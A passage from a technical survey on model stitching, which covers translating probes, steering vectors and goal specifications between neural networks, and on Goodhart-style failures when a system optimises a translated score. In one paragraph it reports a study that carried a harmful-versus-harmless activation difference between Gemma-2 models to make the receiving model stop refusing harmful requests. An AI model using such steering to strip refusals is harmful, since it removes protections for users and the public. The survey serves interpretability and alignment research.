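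Shared errors are harder to find, because $D$ is near zero when both scores are wrong in the same way. How common they are depends heavily on the inputs. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, the two groups of networks had average error rates of 1.40% and 1.52% at the end of training, and paired networks gave different labels on 2.74% of inputs. Paired networks therefore gave the same wrong label on at most about 0.09% of inputs, so nearly every error produced a disagreement. Shared errors were much more common on ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 real photographs that tend to mislead classifiers. Wang and colleagues report that VGG16BN and ResNet34 gave the same wrong label on 3,149 of them, or 42%, all of which a search for disagreements would miss.

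Adding a third network helps find an error that two networks share only if the third doesn't make it too. Otherwise people have to label inputs on which the networks agree. Ranking inputs by disagreement doesn't help them choose which of these to label, so finding a shared error that occurs once in 100,000 inputs takes about 300,000 human labels.

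## Does fitting a map on constructed inputs give a better test?

Fitting a map on constructed inputs gives a better test of whether two networks rely on the same information, but it doesn't produce a better map. The test also fails to detect a wrong map when the sender has the information but the fitting data left the map undetermined.

The searches described so far test a map that is already fitted. Athanasiadis and colleagues instead include the constructed inputs when fitting the map. They call this invariance-aware stitching because the result depends on the sender's invariances, which are changes to an input that leave the sender's activation the same.

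### Invariance-aware stitching

The method has four steps:

1. For each fitting image $x$, construct an identically represented input $x'$ for the sender, starting from random noise.
2. Start the map from a direct match on 500 ordinary images, so that this fit and an ordinary one begin at the same place.
3. Fit the map on the constructed images, with the receiver's own response to $x'$ as the target.
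4. Run the stitched network on ordinary test images and compare its outputs with the receiver's.

With soft-label matching, step 3 solves

$$\min_{M,b}\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\,\mathcal{L}\big(g_R(Mh_S(x')+b),\;g_R(h_R(x'))\big)\big]$$

The map receives nearly the same activations as in an ordinary fit, because $h_S(x')\approx h_S(x)$. Only the target changes, from the receiver's response to $x$ to its response to $x'$. If the receiver responds similarly to the two images, both fits should give the same map. If it doesn't, the map learns to turn the sender's activation for a zebra into the receiver's response to an image that may look like static. In step 4 the map does this to the activations for real zebras too, and the score drops.

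For the sender that encodes only colour, an ordinary fit on red circles and blue squares gives the map $c$, which is right on every picture in that collection. A constructed input replaces each picture with one that has the same colour and a random shape. The receiver's shape score for a red replacement is +1 half the time and −1 the other half, so the best map for the replacements outputs 0. That map is off by 1 on an ordinary red circle, which shows that the sender's encoding lacks shape information.

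Fitting the map to true labels would hide the problem. Each replacement keeps the label of the image it replaces, so the map would still learn to turn "red" into "circle", as in an ordinary fit. The target therefore has to be the receiver's own response. Athanasiadis and colleagues use the label version to check the replacements, since it should give almost the same result as ordinary stitching.

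They score the stitched network by agreement probability instead of accuracy. If $p$ and $q$ are the two networks' lists of class probabilities for an image, this is

$$\frac{p\cdot q}{\max(p\cdot p,\;q\cdot q)}$$

averaged over the test images. If the receiver gives 90% zebra and 10% tiger and the stitched network gives 60% and 40%, the score is 0.71, although both would answer "zebra".

### Functional latent alignment

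Direct matching compares activations only at the cut, and soft-label matching compares only the final output. Athanasiadis and colleagues add an objective between the two, functional latent alignment, which compares activations at the cut and at layers after it. Let $a_l(x)$ be the receiver's own activation at layer $l$ and $\tilde a_l(x)$ the stitched network's. With the cut at layer $j$ and the last layer before the classifier numbered $p$, the objective is

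$$\min_{M,b}\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{p-j+1}\sum_{l=j}^{p}\frac{\lVert\tilde a_l(x)-a_l(x)\rVert}{\lVert a_l(x)\rVert}\right]$$

The first term of the sum is direct matching, apart from the scaling. Direct matching penalises an error of 1 in a translated activation equally whether or not the entry affects the later layers. Functional latent alignment also penalises the error at the cut, but adds a further penalty at any later layers it affects. The objective leaves out the final output so that the map can't be fitted to irregularities in how the receiver classifies inputs.

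The first version of *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment* (2025) presents this objective as the more reliable measure overall. It also suggests that earlier work underrated direct matching, partly because that work fitted the maps on only 100 images. A later version tests more kinds of network, adds the constructed inputs, and reports no clear winner among the objectives.

### Senders that rely on something else

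The main experiment stitched four kinds of sender into the same ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10:

- the receiver itself
- a network that differs only in its random start
- a network that learned its features without labels and then had a classifier trained on top
- a network trained on images with added coloured pixels, where the colour gives away the class

The last network relies almost entirely on the pixels and does only slightly better than chance without them. The receiver never learned to use the pixels, so it does about equally well with or without them. Athanasiadis and colleagues fitted and tested this pairing on images with the pixels to give each network the information it relies on.

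With ordinary fitting, every objective gave high agreement at late cuts, even for the pixel network. Direct matching did too, although it had looked much safer in the self-stitching tests by Balogh and Jelasity. At earlier cuts, direct matching often showed a mismatch. The class clusters that Smith and colleagues described probably explain the difference, because a pixel that reveals the class is enough to put an image near the right cluster.

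With constructed inputs, agreement for the pixel network quickly fell to chance as the cut moved deeper. The drop became steadily sharper from the first sender in the list to the last, as expected. Fitting to true labels on the same images still gave high agreement, so the images had kept what the sender needed to identify the class, and the drop came from the receiver's different response to them.

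The result held for VGG-16 (an older convolutional network) and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, and for a ResNet-18 and a larger transformer, ViT-Base, on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. The one clear failure came when Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched ViT-Base to itself. Soft-label matching on constructed inputs didn't recover the correct map, which is the one that changes nothing. A low score from this method on ViT-Base therefore isn't evidence that two networks differ.

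### Cues that neither network has seen

A map can also exploit a cue that neither network learned to use, as with the colour patches that Smith and colleagues fed into a digit network. To measure this, Athanasiadis and colleagues joined a network trained on ten ImageNet classes to the CIFAR-10 network. They fitted the map on CIFAR-10 images with the giveaway pixels, which neither network had seen in training. They then compared agreement on test images with the right pixels for their class and on test images with another class's pixels. The two scores are equal if the map ignores the pixels.

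With ordinary fitting, every objective produced a gap. It was largest when each class had its pixel in a fixed place, and it shrank as the cue became harder to use. Fitting on constructed inputs greatly reduced the gap, often to nearly zero. Some of this reduction may be less impressive than it looks, because a stitched network that hardly agrees with the receiver has little agreement to lose when the pixels change. Athanasiadis and colleagues also tested two networks trained for the same task, where agreement should be easier to reach. The gap with ordinary fitting was smaller, and constructed inputs again reduced it.

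The objectives differed more on transformers. Soft-label matching generally gave the highest agreement but still used the pixels to some extent. On the small transformer, direct matching removed the effect best, but it generally found the least agreement of the three. A strict objective may miss a useful map, and a lenient one may produce a match that comes from the map rather than the networks, so a tester has to accept some of one error to avoid the other.

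### Are robust and ordinary networks compatible?

Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, stitched robust (adversarially trained) and ordinary ResNet-18s together on CIFAR-10, fitting the maps to labels. One of their robust networks was 84.6% accurate on ordinary images and 56.7% under attack, compared with 90.7% and 0% for their main ordinary network. The stitched network's accuracy on ordinary images stayed between those of the two originals, whichever cut they chose and whichever network was the sender.

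Accuracy under attack, however, vanished after the first few layers when the sender was an ordinary network. It survived only at late cuts with a robust sender and an ordinary receiver. Fitting the map on attacked images let two robust networks stay accurate on both clean and attacked images, but it mostly failed for mixed pairs. Some of the maps for mixed pairs sent nearly every image to a single class, which gives 10% accuracy regardless of the attack.

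Balogh and Jelasity attribute the success of late cuts to the same class clusters. As evidence, they showed that the last layers were interchangeable even between a network trained on CIFAR-10 and one trained on house numbers. They conclude that robust and ordinary networks have representations that differ but are compatible when judged by accuracy, and they stress that similarity is meaningful only with respect to a specified function.

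Athanasiadis and colleagues tested the same kinds of pair with agreement probability. Ordinary fitting again made robust and ordinary networks look compatible on unaltered images, while constructed inputs revealed clear differences. Both papers' results can hold, because a pair can reach the same accuracy while ignoring different things. Pairs of robust networks consistently agreed more than any other pairing, including pairs of ordinary networks. So besides differing from robust networks, ordinary networks have peculiar invariances of their own, as Feather and colleagues showed with metamers.

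Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, had already altered images to match a network's activations, but they started from a photograph of a different class instead of noise. A web page about the method, *a better index of similarity*, explains its purpose with the example of a network that recognises cats by their tails. Changing a toucan's photograph to match that network's activation for a cat adds a tail but no cat's ears. A second network that looks for ears then won't respond, although both networks respond to normal pictures of cats. CKA on such images was much lower between different architectures than researchers had assumed, and it rose with robustness. Jones and colleagues concluded that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations. Nanda and colleagues likewise found that robust ResNets and VGG networks shared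 most of their invariances, whereas ordinary networks shared them mainly among ResNets.

"Universal" goes too far, judging by a later test. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, compared networks at several levels of robustness, using four measures of similarity and three datasets (ImageNet, a 100-class subset of it, and CIFAR-10). As robustness increased, they found these changes:

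| | On ordinary images | On altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of activations | Rose on ImageNet, not consistently on the other two | Rose on all three |
| Agreement on labels | Fell | Rose |

Klabunde and colleagues traced the falling agreement to the networks' final classifiers. When they trained new classifiers on the activations of the most robust ImageNet networks, agreement rose above that of the original robust networks and the ordinary ones, even though the new classifiers were less accurate. This also fits the stitching results, because a stitched network uses the receiver's classifier, so differences between the two original classifiers can't lower its score.

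Concept translation therefore depends on the choice of networks as well as the choice of map. Two robust networks are better candidates because they are more likely to be insensitive to the same changes in the input, but their labels may still differ on ordinary photographs.

### How far to trust a low score

Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent standard for how similar two networks are, and they judge their method by whether it gives the expected answer where intuition is clear. The pixel network is a fair case because it barely works without its pixels. A test that rates it as similar to an ordinary classifier has missed an important difference. Nobody knows how similar a robust and an ordinary network are, so the lower score there shows that they differ but not whether the size of the difference is right.

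The constructed images may also exaggerate differences that rarely matter. They start as noise, and Nanda and colleagues found that even ordinary networks that differ only in their random initialization often label such images differently. A low score may therefore come largely from images that no camera would produce. A tester interested only in photographs could start from another photograph, as Jones and colleagues did, or use an image generator, but restricting the images this way could also hide real differences.

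All the experiments used image classifiers. The method would need another way to construct inputs for language models, because words can't be changed in tiny steps as pixels can.

### Why the fitted map isn't the one to use

A map fitted on constructed inputs learns to reproduce the receiver's response to those inputs. If the two networks are insensitive to different properties of the input, this map will do worse on photographs than an ordinary map. In the colour example, it returned 0 for every picture, while the ordinary map was right on every red circle and blue square. The drop in the score is a useful warning, but anyone translating concepts between these networks should still fit the map on inputs like those it will be used on.

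The method also leaves one of the main risks untouched. A constructed input has nearly the same sender activation as the image it replaces, so the fit covers the same directions in the sender's activation space as before. Any direction missing from the original fitting data is still missing. The three senders from the shape and colour example show the consequence. (As before, $m$ records whether shape and colour match.)

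| Sender's activation | Replacement for a red circle | Map's shape score for a red circle (receiver: +1) | Map's shape score for a red square (receiver: −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ | Red, either shape | 0 | 0 |
| $(s,c)$ | Red circle | +1 | 0 |
| $(c,m)$ | Red circle | +1 | +1 |

The test is scored on the original kind of picture, so it flags only the first sender. The other two get a perfect score even though their maps are wrong on a red square. A good result suggests that the sender has the information the receiver uses on familiar inputs. It isn't evidence that the map will work on infrared images if the fitting data contain none.

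The published scores are for whole outputs, but the same method could test a single concept. A tester would fit one map on ordinary images and another on their constructed replacements, both by direct matching, and compute $D$ for "striped" with each map on held-out photographs. If $D$ is small for the first map and large for the second, the first probably predicts "striped" from something that usually accompanies stripes. The tester would then collect real photographs that show stripes without that feature, or the feature without stripes.

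## Do concepts carried between language models still work on new text?

Concepts carried between language models often still work on a new kind of text, though usually less well than the receiving model's own version. In the most demanding test, researchers used Wikipedia sentences to fit the maps between models, then tested the concepts on customer reviews and on true and false answers to questions. Directions that detect a concept kept 81% to 91% of their performance, while directions that change a model's behaviour kept 44% to 93% of their effect. Other studies used closely related models or tested new words instead of new kinds of text, and these tests are often easier.

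### Reading a concept and changing behaviour

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At each layer, it computes an activation for every token. Researchers use directions in activation space in two ways. A probe, such as the concept direction for stripes, detects a concept in the activation. A steering vector changes the model's behavior when researchers add it to the activation while the model is running, because the later layers continue from the altered activation. For example, a steering vector for dogs makes the model more likely to write about dogs. The usual steering vector is the mean difference, which is the mean activation of texts with the concept minus that of texts without it.

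The best probe can be a poor steering vector. Suppose the first entry of an activation is $c+n$ and the second is $n$, where $c$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $n$ depends on the statement's length. The probe $(1,-1)$ subtracts the second entry from the first and returns $c$ exactly. But if true and false statements are equally long on average, their means differ only in the first entry, so the mean difference points along $(1,0)$. Adding $(1,-1)$ to the activation would also lower the second entry, and the later layers might treat the statement as shorter.

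Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found this split in real models. They built a series of directions running from a classifier-like probe to the plain mean difference, and adjusted the strength of each push so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences equally. In three models, for both truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was always closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. For truthfulness, a direction at or near the best probe had 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. In Gemma, the mean difference barely detected true answers but still steered the model towards them.

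### Two rules for carrying a direction

Let $A$ be the model in which researchers found a direction, and $B$ the model in which they want to use it. They fit one map each way:

$$h_B\approx M_{AB}\,h_A+b_{AB},\qquad h_A\approx M_{BA}\,h_B+b_{BA}$$

A steering vector $\delta$ is a displacement. When the activation in $A$ moves from $h_A$ to $h_A+\delta$, its translation moves by

$$\big(M_{AB}(h_A+\delta)+b_{AB}\big)-\big(M_{AB}\,h_A+b_{AB}\big)=M_{AB}\,\delta$$

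The constant cancels, so a steering vector moves forward through the matrix alone.

A probe $w$ turns an activation of $A$ into a score. To use it in $B$, replace $h_A$ by its estimate from $h_B$:

$$w\cdot h_A\approx w\cdot(M_{BA}\,h_B+b_{BA})=(M_{BA}^{\top}w)\cdot h_B+w\cdot b_{BA}$$

We therefore translate a probe with the transpose of the reverse map. The right-hand side is the earlier translated concept score, with $B$ as the sender and $A$ as the receiver.

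The two rules can give very different vectors. Suppose $B$ stores the length entry ten times as large as $A$ does, so that its activation is $(c+n,\,10n)$. The probe rule turns $(1,-1)$ into $(1,-0.1)$, which still returns $c$. Multiplying the probe by $M_{AB}$ instead gives $(1,-10)$, whose score is $c-99n$ and depends almost entirely on length. Conversely, the probe rule gives the wrong vector for steering. Raising $n$ by 1 moves the activation by $(1,1)$ in $A$ and $(1,10)$ in $B$, but the probe rule would turn $(1,1)$ into $(1,0.1)$. The two rules agree when the map is a rotation, because its inverse equals its transpose.

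Probes and steering vectors work poorly when they are carried between models with the wrong rule. When Sadeghi and Becker used the steering rule to carry probes into Gemma, the probes kept at most 17% of their performance. Steering vectors carried from Gemma with the probe rule had almost no effect, or a slightly negative one.

Both rules apply in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025), which transfers sparse autoencoders between models. A sparse autoencoder describes an activation as a sum of a few features from a very long list. Each feature has one vector that detects it and another that writes it back into the activation. To use a small model's autoencoder in a larger model, Chen and colleagues translate the larger model's activation into the small model's space, apply the autoencoder, and translate the result back. The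 detecting vectors follow the probe rule and the writing vectors follow the steering rule.

In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) depart from the steering rule by adding the map's constant, $b$, to each steering vector they carry. This shifts every vector by the same amount in the same direction, whatever its concept. Two opposite vectors, $v$ and $-v$, become $Mv+b$ and $-Mv+b$, which are opposite only if $b$ is zero. The error may be small when $b$ is small compared with $Mv$.

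### Maps fitted on neutral text

Sadeghi and Becker carried truthfulness and sentiment between three models from different families, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted their maps without concept labels, by ridge regression on 6,400 Wikipedia sentences, each used once in full and once as its first half. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions with true and false answers, for truthfulness and Yelp reviews for sentiment.

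They scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5, so they compared how far each probe scored above 0.5. If $B$'s own probe reaches 0.96 and the carried one reaches 0.89, the carried probe's margin is $0.39/0.46$, or 85%, of the margin for $B$'s own. For steering, they measured how far the carried vector shifted $B$'s preference towards the true answer, or towards positive words after the opening of a review. They compared this shift with the one produced by $B$'s own mean difference.

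| From and to | Truthfulness, probe kept | Truthfulness, steering kept | Sentiment, probe kept | Sentiment, steering kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA to Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| LLaMA to Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen to LLaMA | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen to Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to LLaMA | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

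Steering kept less than probing in 11 of the 12 cases. However, Sadeghi and Becker decided in advance to call a concept strongly shared at 80% or more and weakly shared below 50%. Most steering results fall between those limits, so nine cases are inconclusive. Truthfulness from LLaMA to Gemma counts as shared for probing only, and two other cases count as shared for both probing and steering.

Part of the gap between probing and steering also comes from measuring probes by AUROC. AUROC can't exceed 1, and near that limit a probe can lose a third of the separation between its two groups of scores while keeping about 85% of its above-chance AUROC. Measured by separation, the carried probes kept only 65% to 79%, and they beat steering in 9 of the 12 cases instead of 11. Those cases come from just three models, so a peculiarity of Gemma would affect eight of them.

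A third concept showed the same tendency more strongly. The "unknown" direction separates trivia questions that a model never answered correctly in six attempts from those it answered correctly at least once. Carried probes kept 89% to 96% of their performance. Carried steering vectors, which should make a model say "I don't know" instead of guessing, had only 30% to 79% of the effect of the receiving model's own vector on uncertain wrong answers. This concept is unusual because it applies to different questions for different models. The three models agreed only moderately on which questions they couldn't answer, so a perfect copy of $A$'s judgements would have been wrong for $B$ on some questions.

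### How much did the new text hurt?

The maps themselves were much less accurate on the new text. They explained 48% to 70% of the variation in the other model's activations on Wikipedia sentences left out of the fit, but only 13% to 47% on the TruthfulQA answers and Yelp reviews. LLaMA's truthfulness probe still kept 89% of its performance when carried into Gemma, even though this relies on the map from Gemma to LLaMA, which explained just 15% of the variation on TruthfulQA.

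These results are compatible because a probe uses only one direction and AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose every true answer should score 2 and every false one 0, but the map adds 5 to every score. The AUROC is still perfect, while the concept disagreement is 5 on every answer. A cutoff of 1 would now accept the false answers too. A high AUROC on new text therefore shows that a carried probe still ranks texts well, but not that its scores still mean what they did.

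A similar argument may explain why steering suffers more. If the carried probe contains an error along a direction in which the test texts hardly differ, the error shifts all their scores by nearly the same amount and barely changes their ranking. In a steering vector, the same error pushes every activation in the wrong direction. Sadeghi and Becker also say that part of the steering loss may come from the maps rather than from differences between the models. They fitted no maps on reviews or question-and-answer text for comparison, so their results don't show how much of the loss better-chosen fitting data would remove.

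Only the maps were tested on a new domain. The truthfulness and sentiment directions came from the same datasets they were tested on, TruthfulQA and Yelp reviews, though from different examples. Sadeghi and Becker note that truthfulness probes trained on one dataset can do poorly on another, and they didn't test theirs on other datasets. A probe might keep much less of its performance if both it and the map were used on a new domain.

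A carried vector can also work without resembling the one it replaces. The sentiment vectors carried into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean-difference vector, but produced about 70% of that vector's effect. Most of Gemma's own vector apparently lies along directions unrelated to sentiment. Comparing angles alone would have made these transfers look like complete failures.

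### Transfer within one model family

The other work on whole concepts mostly covers models within a family, which share a tokenizer (the rule for splitting text into tokens) and have similar training data. Bello and colleagues proposed the linear representation transferability hypothesis, that an affine map relates the activations of such models. They picture a large shared set of features, of which each model keeps a compressed version. If two models use the same features with the same strengths on every input, and the first model's compression loses nothing the second one needs, an affine map converts the first model's activations into the second's.

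The hypothesis implies little about new domains because it applies only to inputs with the "same coverage" as the training data, a condition that Bello and colleagues deliberately leave informal. They also accept that several maps may fit, especially from a smaller model to a larger one. These maps may disagree on inputs unlike the data used to fit them.

In their main test, they took the difference between a model's activations on harmless and harmful requests, carried it between Gemma-2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and used it to make the receiving model stop refusing harmful requests. They fitted one map on general training text alone and another on a mixture that was one-third chat. They report that with both maps, the carried vector worked like the receiving model's own. This is a rare comparison between fitting with and without text from the target domain. But each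 point on their curves averages only 15 responses, so a refusal rate near 50% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, and a moderate benefit from the chat text could easily go unnoticed.

Chen and colleagues trained both maps together on general internet text, with a penalty on the cycle error. For the same two sizes of Gemma-2, stitching the small model into the large one gave a prediction loss 39% above the large model's own, but a round trip raised the small model's loss by less than 1%. The one-way increase was smaller for the GPT-2 models, at 11%.

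In tests by Chen and colleagues, a probe from the smaller of two Pythia models was about as accurate on the larger model's translated activations as a probe trained on the larger model, averaged over eight classification datasets. Steering was less reliable. They used parliamentary proceedings to make vectors for answering in other European languages, then tested them on 163 ordinary prompts that didn't ask for any particular language. The carried vectors worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others, so the average is unrepresentative of most of them. Vectors for following general formatting instructions gave weaker results.

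Chen and colleagues had another language model rewrite sentences to keep the structure but change the subject, for example from buying fruit to fostering pets. In the GPT-2 pair, sparse autoencoder features that responded to every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, mostly transferred well. Features tied to the subject tended to transfer either very well or very badly, which suggests that some subject-specific concepts are lost. After transfer, one structural feature kept its original effect on one component of the larger model but had the opposite effect on another.

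Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted a map between models without running any text through them. A language model has an output vector for each token and predicts a token more strongly when the final activation points along that token's vector. They matched the output vectors of 100,000 tokens between two models by least squares, then used the resulting matrix to carry steering vectors from the middle layers. Within the Llama 3 family, they tested seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and hallucination, on multiple-choice questions. In the GPT-2 family, they tried to reduce toxic language on 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke it. In most cases, steering with the carried vectors produced trends similar to those from the originals.

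This is surprising because the map was made without using the activations it was supposed to translate. Lee and colleagues suggest that it works because each layer adds its output to the activation it received, so a change made in a middle layer partly remains at the end, where the output vectors apply. This explanation makes the method most plausible for concepts closely tied to particular words.

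### New words and new domains

A concept can be missing from the fitting data even when the domain is familiar. Murphy and Brostow (2026) tested this case across model families in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. For each word, they computed the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce the word, averaged over many passages. They fitted a rotation between two models using the directions for 6,000 words, then tested it on 300 other words with different stems, so that "dogs" in the fit couldn't help with "dog" in the test.

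Across 56 pairings of models from different families, adding a rotated vector at a middle layer ranked the intended word first among 2,500 candidates 95.5% of the time, compared with 98.2% for the receiver's own vector. Murphy and Brostow also checked the effects on other words, since adding a vector for "dog" should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". At a late layer, the rotated vectors' effects on other words had a correlation of 0.72 with those of the receiver's own vectors, while the best linear map reached 0.78. Their headline figure of 92% is the ratio of these two correlations, so it compares the rotation with the best linear map, not with a perfect translation.

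The map was not fitted on the 300 test words, but they probably introduced few new directions. If "elephant" is missing from the fitting data, its vector may still be mostly a combination of the vectors for words like "zoo", "trunk" and "animal", and 6,000 vectors can cover nearly every direction in a space of a few thousand dimensions. Murphy and Brostow describe their main tests as limited to the directions spanned by the fitted words. A new domain can use directions that barely appear in the fitting data, where the data don't determine the map. It can also change how the two models' activations relate. Text can be unfamiliar in these ways even without new words, since Wikipedia may contain every word of an angry review but few passages that sound like one.

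Rotations did much worse between language models and image classifiers trained without text. They were fitted on fewer than 600 class names and tested on 120 other classes, where the carried vectors had only 20% to 23% of the effect of the receiving network's own vectors. The best linear map did little better. Here too the test classes were new to the map, but the fit had included both kinds of network.

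The five studies therefore test quite different things:

| Study | Fitting data | New at test time | Crosses model families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Becker | Wikipedia sentences | Kind of text (reviews, question answers) | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | General internet text | Datasets and prompts | No |
| Bello and colleagues | General training text, with or without chat | Requests; also the kind of text when the fit had no chat | No |
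| Lee and colleagues | Output vectors of tokens | Any running text | No |
| Murphy and Brostow | Vectors for 6,000 words | Words | Yes |

Only Murphy and Brostow deliberately excluded the tested concepts from the fitting data. The other four studies fitted their maps without concept labels, but the data could still have included text about dogs, opinions or foreign languages.

### Rare and adversarial text

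The language experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closest to testing rare text. They found that steering vectors tended to transfer better for more common languages. The maps may be worse for rare languages because they were fitted on little text in those languages, or the smaller model may represent them poorly. Testing the rare-language vectors in the smaller model would help separate these explanations.

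Lee and colleagues found a more extreme case among single tokens. Most tokens had similar neighbours in different models of a family, but some had completely different ones. They suspect that these tokens, like "SolidGoldMagikarp", rarely appeared in training, so their vectors are still close to the random values each model started with. No map fitted on other tokens could translate such vectors. Murphy and Brostow avoided the problem by using only words that are among the 40,000 most frequent in English and are a single token in all five families.

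None of the main experiments in these studies searches for text on which a carried concept fails. The harmful requests that Bello and colleagues used, and TruthfulQA's questions about common falsehoods, are hard for a model to handle well, but nobody chose them to make two models disagree. Random test texts are unlikely to reveal such failures. Sadeghi and Becker tested sentiment on 1,000 reviews, about half of them positive. If one sarcastic or oddly worded positive review scored below every negative one, the AUROC would fall by only about 0.002.

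## Does a goal survive translation when a system acts on it?

A translated goal can fail even if the translation is accurate on average, because a system that picks the highest-scoring outcome tends to pick one whose score is too high. How much worse the outcome is depends on how the errors are distributed, which the average error doesn't show. The most closely related experiments join parts of separately trained game-playing agents. None of the studies described here measures whether a system still chooses good outcomes when it acts on a goal translated from another network's concepts.

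### From a score to a choice

A goal specification is a function of a network's concepts that scores outcomes so that a system can choose between them. Suppose somebody writes "keep the patient free of pain" as a direction $w$ in the receiver's activation space, pointing away from pain. A care robot built on the sender predicts the outcome $x$ of each possible action, translates the sender's activation for $x$ into the receiver's space, scores it along $w$, and picks the action with the highest score. Let $U$ be this translated score, $V$ the score of the receiver's own activation for $x$, and $Z=U-V$ the error, whose size is the concept disagreement. We treat $V$ as the true value, although the receiver can be wrong too.

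A test that averages the disagreement gives every outcome the same weight, but a system that acts on the scores picks only the highest-scoring outcome. That outcome may score highest because it is good or because the map overrates it, while outcomes that the map underrates are less likely to be picked. Picking the highest score therefore selects for the map's errors as well as for value, much like the gradient searches for disagreement, although nobody intends it to.

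### The normal case

Suppose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and errors follow an independent one with mean 0 and variance $v$. If an outcome scores $s$ and its true value is $V$, its error must be $s-V$. The probability density of $V$ given the score is then proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{V^2}{2}\Big)\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(s-V)^2}{2v}\Big)$$

Completing the square turns this into a normal distribution for $V$ with mean

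$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U=s]=\frac{s}{1+v}$$

The rest of the score, $sv/(1+v)$, is expected error. If a system picks the best of 10,000 outcomes, the averages are:

| Error variance $v$ | Share of the score that is true value | Translated score of the chosen outcome | Its true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 3.87 | 3.83 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 4.04 | 3.67 |
| 1 | 50% | 5.45 | 2.72 |

The best of the 10,000 has an average true value of 3.85, so an error variance of 0.01 barely reduces the true value obtained. But $v$ can change with the domain. In the earlier example of a thin direction, a shift raised the mean squared error from 0.0001 to 1, which would lower the share of true value from 99.99% to 50%.

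*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the same formula for any means and variances. It adds that if this were the only problem, raising the score would always raise the true value. The true value didn't always rise in its experiments, so the errors there must have broken one of the assumptions.

If $v$ is the same for every outcome, correcting for the expected error doesn't change the choice, because dividing all the scores by $1+v$ keeps them in order. The correction can change the choice if $v$ is larger for less familiar outcomes. For example, a system that compares raw scores picks an unfamiliar outcome with a score of 5 and $v=1$ over a familiar one with a score of 3 and $v=0.01$, even though the unfamiliar outcome has an expected value of 2.5 and the familiar one 2.97.

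### Errors that depend on the true value

Let $c$ be the covariance between the true value and the error. If the two are jointly normal, the formula becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U=s]=\frac{1+c}{1+v+2c}\;s$$

On the distribution used for fitting, the error of a least-squares score is uncorrelated with the score, so $c=-v$ and the fraction is exactly 1. The fit has already shrunk the scores by the right amount. A rotation doesn't shrink the scores. In the earlier example of two numbers with a correlation of 0.8, passing the sender's number on unchanged gives an expected true value of 0.8 times the score. Least squares can lose its advantage on a new domain, where its errors may correlate with its scores.

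When $c$ is below −1, the fraction is negative, so higher scores mean lower value. A map that reverses a concept would make the robot choose the most painful outcome available, because $Z=-2V$ gives $v=4$, $c=-2$ and a fraction of −1.

### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. Rare but large translation errors can do the same damage as a heavy tail. Suppose the map overrates one outcome in 10,000 by 10 and is exactly right on the rest. The error variance is about 0.01, as in the first row of the table, and a held-out test on 1,000 random outcomes has a 90% chance of missing the error.

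When the system chooses among 100,000 outcomes, about ten are overrated, and the highest score almost certainly belongs to one of these. That score is about 11.5 on average, while the outcome's true value is about 1.5. The best outcome available has a true value of about 4.4. The formula for normal errors would have given the chosen outcome a true value of 11.4.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a general version. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the required score rises without limit, the expected true value of the outcomes that reach it falls back to the average over all outcomes, which is no better than choosing at random. The name comes from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target.

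Results can be even worse when the errors are heavy-tailed and depend on the true value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) constructs a case where the expected true value falls without limit as the measure rises, even though the error has mean zero and the same variance at every true value. In an example from *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), the true value can't go below 0, and maximising the measure drives the expected true value towards 0.

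*Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes the loss caused by ordinary noise, which it considers the easiest to correct, from failures at extreme scores, where the relation between the measure and the goal changes. These failures are harder to anticipate because they may not appear until a system is powerful enough to reach such outcomes. Choosing less aggressively helps. If the system in the example chose at random from the top 1% of its list, it would have only a 1% chance of choosing an overrated outcome, and the average true value of its choices would be about 2.6.

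### Stitched drivers and landers

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, and training strengthens those that lead to more reward. An agent that plays a video game from the screen has an encoder, which turns each frame into an activation, and a controller, which turns the activation into an action. In *R3L*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) joined the encoder from one agent to the controller from another, separately trained agent.

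The experiments mainly used CarRacing, where the agent drives around a random track that it sees from above. Some agents learned on green, red or blue grass, or with a more distant camera. Others learned a different task on green grass: driving below a speed limit, with the controls in a different order, or without the option to do nothing. The encoder from a red-grass agent was then joined to the controller from a speed-limited agent, and the combination had to drive slowly on red grass, which neither agent had done.

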